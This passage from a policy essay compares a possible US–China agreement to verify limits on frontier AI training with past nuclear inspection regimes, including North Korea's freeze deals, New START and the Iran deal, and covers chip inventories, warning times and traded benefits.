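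The wait could still erode the United States' lead if China did not match it. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Two waits of 90 days, or three of 60, would use up that lead. This is close to the worst case, because companies could do other useful work while they waited.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company called for a conditional pause in June, days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that the call was not genuine and that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, partly because Elon Musk would never slow down. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports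 that by October the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had all called for a slowdown. Such calls are easy to make, but they weaken the claim that nobody would consider slowing down.

A more serious objection is that China is unlikely to accept Amodei's plan, which would ask it to slow down while export controls held it back. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling China to get a mutual deal. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes a more modest proposal, "AI safety in parallel". If each country only worked on safety at home, neither would have to go first, but they would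 learn little about whether the other was keeping its word.

### Three possible orders

| Order | Who carries the risk first | What evidence could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Limits first, inspection later, as in 1994 | A state that keeps the limit without knowing whether the other does | Training logs, the location of chips, and what staff remember |
| Inspection brought forward midway, as in 2008 | A state that has done its part and must now do more for the same benefit | Whatever the state withholds or deletes during the dispute |
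| Inventory first, then limits and benefits in matched steps | A state that reveals its chips before it has received much | Records of training that continues during the count |

The argument for starting with limits is that they can take effect quickly. The 1994 freeze stopped plutonium production for eight years, even though it put off inspections of North Korea's past nuclear activities. But inspectors were at Yongbyon to seal the reactor. Without inspectors in data centres, other states could not tell whether chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers. They could more easily check a ban on building very large data centres, since satellite images showed construction at Horinger 20 months before the first building began operating.

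Delaying inspections would also do more damage than it did in the 1990s. The radioactive by-products in North Korea's fuel decayed at a known rate, so the IAEA could predict how long they would remain useful as evidence, but an operator can delete a training log at any time. The stock of chips to trace would also grow, and at Nvidia's 2026 rate of production it might more than double in a year.

In 2008 the United States asked for verification before it would give North Korea a benefit, although the written agreement had not made verification a condition of that benefit. An AI agreement could easily produce the same dispute. Suppose China opened its declared data centres in return for chips, and Washington then demanded network recorders before shipping the chips. The demand might be reasonable, but China could fairly say it had already earned the chips.

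Some terms would have to change midway, because a cap on training loses its effect as developers find more efficient methods. The parties could avoid a repeat of 2008 by fixing review dates in advance and agreeing that a review cannot cancel benefits already due. But a state might then have to hand over a benefit just after discovering a serious gap in the inspections.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a version of the third order. Makers would give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Inspectors would then track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Engineers would add monitoring features to the chips only later. States would need a certified system of AI regulation to import advanced chips. This order begins with the least intrusive inspections, because inspectors can count chips without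 reading what is on them.

But China would take a risk by going first. A full list would include smuggled chips, and the United States could use it to find and close the supply routes. Both countries might also have to reveal military data centres. To limit these risks, each could hand over a hash of its complete list on the first day and disclose the list in stages, though the hash could not show that the list was complete.

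The bigger problem is delay, since companies would keep training while inspectors completed the inventory. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its successors. If he is right, even a one-year inventory could be too slow. Daley examines an agreement that could start with less. Each state would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but the agreement would not cap their size. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful for giving warning. A state that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to accept even this weaker agreement.

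### What could the two sides trade?

| Benefit | How quickly the giver can stop it | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Future shipments, at once | Every chip already delivered |
| Rented computing power | At once | Models and results already produced |
| Access to a model over the internet | At once | Its answers, including any saved to train another model |
| Model weights | Not at all after delivery | The model |
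| Lower tariffs | When the government changes the rate | Profits already earned |

Chips are the obvious benefit to offer China. Executives at Tencent and DeepSeek have called the shortage of advanced chips their biggest problem, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. But they said this in 2024 and 2025, and recent trade suggests China is now less eager to buy chips.

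In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Chinese authorities reportedly planned to limit purchases of some of these chips (FDD, *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips*, 2025). Washington lifted its ban on Nvidia's H200 in January, but by May nobody had finalised a sale, according to The Washington Times. Reuters, quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, described obstacles on both sides, including an American rule requiring buyers to show that they have adequate security and will not put the chips to military use.

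The United States tightened its chip export controls again in November, just before the Shenzhen summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders left the dispute unresolved. Washington had loosened and tightened the controls within a year, without tying either change to an AI safety agreement. China would have reason to doubt that a promise of chips would last.

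Small shipments would limit how much either side could lose at each step. Suppose the United States delivered a million H100-equivalents in ten shipments of 100,000, each after an agreed inspection. If China stopped cooperating after the fifth shipment, the United States could cancel the rest, but China would keep 500,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, these could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days. The first shipment alone could do so in 29 days, so even a small part of the deal may provide a large amount of computing power.

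The last step needs particular care because a supplier that has delivered everything has nothing left to withhold. The United States faced this problem after it took North Korea off the terrorism list. A continuing supply of chips would work better than a fixed total, since a buyer needs newer chips to keep up. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Cutting off chips would therefore be easier to enforce than cutting off nuclear goods, although Huawei's growth is reducing China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

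The United States could take back access to its models more easily. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic suspended the models entirely for several weeks before restoring access, Fortune reports. The order showed that a government can quickly withdraw access to a model even after release. But it cited only undefined security concerns, which suggests that access may be a poor reward for cooperation. A state that expected to lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct would give up less to obtain it.

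### How much warning would there be?

When the 1994 freeze ended, North Korea needed weeks or months to restart its reactor and reprocess its stored fuel. Operators can put idle AI chips back to work at once, so the warning time depends mainly on the length of the training run:

warning in days = FLOP in the run / (number of chips × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400)

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
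|---|---|---|
| 29,000 | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 81,000, the estimate for Horinger | 36 days | 357 days |
| 290,000 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 1 million | 3 days | 29 days |

The real times would probably be longer for the largest groups of chips, because the state would have to take them from other users and link them efficiently. Even so, every chip that a state receives as a reward shortens the warning other parties would have if it later broke the agreement.

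An unfinished training run would shorten the warning further. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. If a freeze began when a 100-day run was 90 percent complete, the state could resume from a saved copy and finish within ten days of breaking the freeze. That copy would resemble the fuel that North Korea kept in its storage pond. The parties could agree to delete saved copies or encrypt them with keys from both sides, but inspectors could not rule out a hidden duplicate.

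Governments usually respond more slowly than this. In 1993 the Security Council passed a resolution 40 days after the IAEA found North Korea in non-compliance. In that time, the chips at Horinger could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Daley writes that discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives governments "information, not a warning". They could still punish the state or restrict the chips it needs to run the model widely, but they could not recover every copy.

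A right to withdraw on three months' notice, as in the NPT, would create a similar problem if the state stopped observing the limits when it gave notice. With 290,000 chips, it could complete nine runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The agreement could keep limits and inspections in force until the notice expired, but the IAEA took that position with North Korea in 1993 and still could not get into the disputed sites.

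The 2007 plan to make Yongbyon slow to restart has a possible parallel in data centres, where technicians could remove some of the equipment that links thousands of chips and store it under joint seal. Smaller groups of chips could still run many existing models for customers. The state might install replacements, so the delay would depend on how quickly it could obtain them. Removing the equipment would also disrupt lawful work that needs many linked chips.

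### Remedies and their objections

A written protocol would help most with failures like those of 2008. It would list the sites, the samples of work that inspectors may re-run, the date each inspection right takes effect, and the benefit due in return. Both governments would sign the same text, with agreed translations of terms such as "training run" and "incident".

The main objection to demanding full detail is that negotiators often leave a term vague because they cannot agree on it. Christopher Hill's vague 2008 compromise on enrichment kept the talks going, and insisting on detail might have ended them sooner. Technical details can also take a long time to work out. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the verification system for the nuclear test ban, within an established arms control process. For AI, Daley suggests short cycles of joint testing that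 begin before governments fix their positions. The protocol could then include only the methods that had worked, with dates for adding more.

Automatic consequences would save time after a breach. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on graduated steps, such as tougher inspections or the suspension of market access. Scher and colleagues also propose escalating penalties, starting with diplomacy and visa bans. For a quick response, the trigger would have to be something inspectors could see before a run was complete, such as disconnected monitors or missing chips.

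But equipment also fails for innocent reasons. Suppose inspectors had 10,000 recording devices and each broke down once every five years on average. About five or six would fail every day:

10,000 / (5 × 365) ≈ 5.5

The parties could react only when many devices at one site stopped transmitting together and the state did not admit a repair team within, say, 24 hours. Reacting to every device failure would often punish honest states. A power cut might still look like cheating at first, so the initial response should be easy to undo, such as holding back the next chip shipment.

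An automatic response can also end a limit worth keeping, as when the suspension of fuel oil in 2002 ended North Korea's plutonium freeze. Penalties for one breach should therefore leave the other limits and inspections in force, but the punished state may abandon those too, as North Korea did.

States could begin preserving records before they agreed on anything else. Chip makers would keep serial numbers, sale dates and the names of first buyers. AI companies would keep logs showing when each large training run began and ended, which chips it used and how much power it drew. They could keep the logs private and deposit only the hashes with a third party. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million log files would fill 32 megabytes. If inspections began three years later, inspectors could ask for selected logs and check them against the hashes.

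A company could still deposit the hash of a false log, and a run it never recorded would have no hash. Inspectors would have to compare the logs with electricity bills, chip sales and what staff tell them.

Governments may resist preserving evidence for the same reason North Korea did, which is that it could later be used against them. A company that had bought smuggled chips would be keeping proof of its own offence. The parties could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but that would reward smuggling and might encourage more of it before the deadline. They could reduce that incentive by limiting the amnesty to chips that reached their owners before the negotiations became public. The makers' sale dates would help to establish which chips qualified.

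## Would the leading AI states behave as North Korea did?

Most of the failures described so far involved one country, North Korea, which is poor and isolated. An AI agreement would depend mainly on the United States and China, which differ from it in ways that could make inspection easier and in a few ways that could make it harder.

### What set North Korea apart

| | North Korea | The United States and China |
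|---|---|---|
| Economy | Small, and close to collapse in the 1990s | The two largest in the world |
| Fear of attack | Feared an American attack, at first without a nuclear deterrent | Both have nuclear weapons |
| Trade | Few ties to lose | Each buys goods from the other that it could not quickly replace |
| Inspection | Many governments checked North Korea, which could check nobody | Each would inspect the other |
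| Penalties | The Security Council could impose sanctions | Either government can veto them |

The first four rows give some reason for optimism. A government that expects an invasion may treat an inspector's list of its sites as a target list, and a government short of money may try to sell inspectors access, as North Korea did at Kumchang-ri. The United States and China have less reason to do either.

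But rich countries can hide more and resist pressure for longer. China can make some of its own chips, and no outside authority could force China or the United States to open a data centre. Both may also have more to gain from cheating, because advanced AI could bring economic growth as well as military power.

The strength of the comparison also depends on why the earlier deals collapsed. If North Korea's leaders never meant to disarm, a more sincere government might behave differently. But if the deals failed because neither side could bind its future governments, the United States and China have the same problem.

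### The record of stronger inspection systems

Nuclear verification has worked much better overall than it did in North Korea. Baker compared inspection systems for three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American arms treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia, and nuclear test bans. In each category, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure, though weaker, earlier systems did fail. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under safeguards agreements without the Additional Protocol. Even so, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT, although seven non-nuclear members have tried.

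But the strong systems have had few real tests. Iran is the only known case of a state pursuing a weapons programme under the Additional Protocol. Under the arms treaties with extensive inspections, the only accusation of a serious secret breach came from the United States, which said that Russia had developed and flight-tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The sensor network for the test ban detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but North Korea announced those itself. That leaves two attempts at concealment, and a system that caught only half of all violations would have a one in four chance of catching both.

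There is also a problem of selection, because the states that accept strong inspection may be the ones least likely to cheat. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want a secret weapons programme. If 81 of the 90 honest states accept the Additional Protocol but only 2 of the 10 would-be cheats do, then:

- inside the Protocol, 2 of 83 states want to cheat, or 2.4 percent;
- outside it, 8 of 17 do, or 47 percent.

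The states inside the agreement would look almost 20 times more honest than those outside even if the inspections were useless. Baker suggests another explanation: few attempts to cheat on the arms treaties are known because both sides thought they would be caught. Both explanations are probably partly true. The best way to separate them is to look at a distrusted state that accepted strong inspection under pressure, as Iran did in 2015.

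### Could AI verification become manageable?

Baker infers from the nuclear record that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have already overcome. The main ones are secrecy, cost, and a lack of legal powers and precedents. For each, Baker finds a nuclear verification system that faced a similar or worse problem and still worked. For example, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

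This argument's weakness is that it considers each difficulty separately. The arms treaties dealt with the military secrets of two great powers, while IAEA inspectors dealt mostly with civilian industry in other states. An AI agreement would have to deal with both at once. If negotiators had an 80 percent chance of overcoming each of three independent difficulties, they would have only a 51 percent chance of overcoming all three.

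The inference also depends on two preparations, one of which is developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them. A determined state could probably defeat today's methods. Baker's conclusion is therefore about what verification could become, and does not show that states could rely on it now.

The other preparation is to set up a limited inspection system early and strengthen it later, as happened over many years with all the strongest nuclear systems. The Soviet Union refused inspections under the first arms agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, and it accepted them for missiles only in 1987. The IAEA took 26 years to move from its model safeguards agreement to the Additional Protocol, and governments acted only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. A similar near miss with AI might leave copies of a dangerous model in circulation, and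 later reforms could not retrieve them.

### South Africa

Inspectors can learn a lot from a government that wants to prove it has disarmed, as they did in South Africa. According to Baker, South Africa's cooperation also helped the IAEA work out what it would need to verify that a state had no undeclared facilities. Governments sometimes reveal old programmes after a change of leaders or incentives, as Brazil and Libya did.

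South Africa's disarmament is a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave, because neither intends to give up AI. Even a government that did give it up would have more trouble proving it than South Africa did. South Africa could account for the uranium from its six weapons, but a state that deleted a model could not show that it had kept no copy.

### American and Russian inspectors

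The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer match, since each side inspected the other. The latest, New START, took effect in February 2011 and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Both used all 18 in the first year, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads as long as the number was still clear, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. By about 2020 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

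Mutual inspection under New START gave the United States and Russia a reason to keep their own sites open, because a side that refused inspections could lose access to the other's sites. It also meant that one refusal could end the arrangement. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) dates Russia's failure to allow inspections to 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its data and suspending inspections of U.S. forces, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

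American officials judged that Russia was likely below the ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, although they could no longer verify the precise number. They could judge this partly because missiles, submarines and bombers are hard to hide from satellites and change slowly. If AI inspections stopped, an old count of chips would still be useful for a while, but it would not show what the chips were now being used for.

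New START expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had proposed keeping its limits for another year, but President Trump did not respond, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026). In May Trump suggested a cap on warheads that would include China. China has been cool to such a pact and has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, DeCamp reported in *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines* (2026). Their joint statement, as quoted there, set no limits and provided for no inspections.

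China's reluctance matters for AI because China is behind the United States in AI as well as in nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow inspected each other as rough equals, but a weaker state has more to lose from openness because inspectors would show its rival how far behind it was.

### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, three European powers and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It also began to apply the Additional Protocol. The IAEA reported that its inspectors could visit every location they needed to. In May 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments, according to UN News' *Iran deal represents ‘significant verification gain’* (2018).

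Strong inspection had therefore worked on a state that other governments distrusted, which counts against the view that inspection only appears to work in honest states. It did not prevent the deal from breaking down, and Iran responded by openly expanding its programme. But Iran kept applying the Protocol for some time, and inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, and Baker reports that Iran struggled to explain them.

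Monitoring began to fail before anyone attacked Iran. Crisis Group quotes an earlier warning by Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, that Iran's failure to give access to monitoring equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to track the programme. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but a bombing campaign by Israel and the United States began that day and the visit never took place. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

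The agency has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that inspectors should normally check such material every month but had been unable to for 17 months. Grossi said in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. In the quarter before the IAEA Board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors saw only the Bushehr power plant.

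At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). The ambassador had a point, since the bombing prevented a visit that was already planned. Iran also has good reason to fear that accurately disclosing where its uranium is would guide the next strike. But the attacks cannot explain why Iran had obstructed monitoring years earlier.

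Some Iranian members of parliament now want to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports on the debate.

An air strike on an American or Chinese data centre is much less likely, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage by hackers would be easier to deny. A government that feared sabotage would hesitate to give a rival the location and layout of its largest data centres, even if it had nothing to hide.

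### Inspector and inspected at once

If the United States and China inspected each other, each would have reason to limit its demands. In 2008 American officials asked North Korea for access to any site on request, knowing that nobody would ask the same of them. An American negotiator who wanted such access in China would have to persuade the Pentagon and American AI companies to accept Chinese inspectors on the same terms.

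The United States might be the more reluctant of the two. Baker found that states worried most about inspection of industries where they led. Major uranium producers, for instance, opposed safeguards on mines. American companies lead in AI chips and models, so they have the most secrets to protect.

Fear of commercial disadvantage was also widespread when governments negotiated the NPT. The states with nuclear weapons eased it by voluntarily putting their own civilian plants under safeguards. Mutual inspection of AI companies could offer similar reassurance, provided that inspectors kept what they learned confidential. Baker quotes an IAEA report that there had been no substantiated leak of safeguards information and no complaint about one from an inspected state. The second claim is hard to reconcile with North Korea's accusations in the 1990s. Iran has also raised concerns about confidentiality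 recently, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

Another complication is that a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. The government could then punish the company and preserve the agreement. North Korea never had that option because the state ran its nuclear plants. But a government could also order a violation and blame the company. To tell whether the government was involved, inspectors would need access to contracts, payments and staff, which might require new laws in the United States. Baker notes that governments repeatedly objected to nuclear inspection proposals for this reason.

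China would also have to ask whether the United States, which left the Iran deal while inspections were working, would stay in the agreement. There is less evidence about how China would behave, because it has never had a treaty with the United States that limited both countries' nuclear forces and let each inspect the other's.

### States outside the agreement

Even if both powers kept their promises, other states could stay out. Baker writes that states outside an AI agreement would have to be cautious enough, far enough behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked from dangerous development. North Korea is unlikely to be cautious, but it is probably too far behind to train the largest models, since the 29,000 chips needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $870 million at $30,000 each.

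North Korea can use AI models that others have trained. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians found that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had set up software to run AI models on its own computers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). The tools could help the group automate attacks, search stolen documents and write more convincing fraudulent messages. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* adds that running the models locally helped the group avoid monitoring. Genians' findings are better evidence of preparation than of successful attacks.

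A small data centre would be enough to run many copies. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion FLOP to produce each token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Suppose North Korea had 100 chips that ran the model at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for training, and each copy wrote 50 tokens a second. The number of copies working at once would be:

(100 × 4 × 10^13) / (1.4 × 10^11 × 50) ≈ 570

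The chips would draw about 140 kilowatts, far too little for satellites to pick out the site. The same chips could run stolen weights of a similar size.

An agreement between the large powers would help with this problem by slowing the arrival of stronger models that outsiders could steal or download. But it would also give outsiders time to catch up. If computing needs kept falling by two-thirds each year, the chips to match that $870 million run would cost about $32 million after three years. The decline might slow if the powers also restricted research, though outsiders could keep using everything already published.

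The United States and China could delay outsiders further by protecting the weights of their strongest models and agreeing not to release them for download. They would also have to keep chips from reaching states outside the agreement. Enforcing this against North Korea would require China's cooperation, and the decline in UN sanctions monitoring since 2024 suggests that cooperation would be hard to get. Neither country could take back the models that Kimsuky and others already have.
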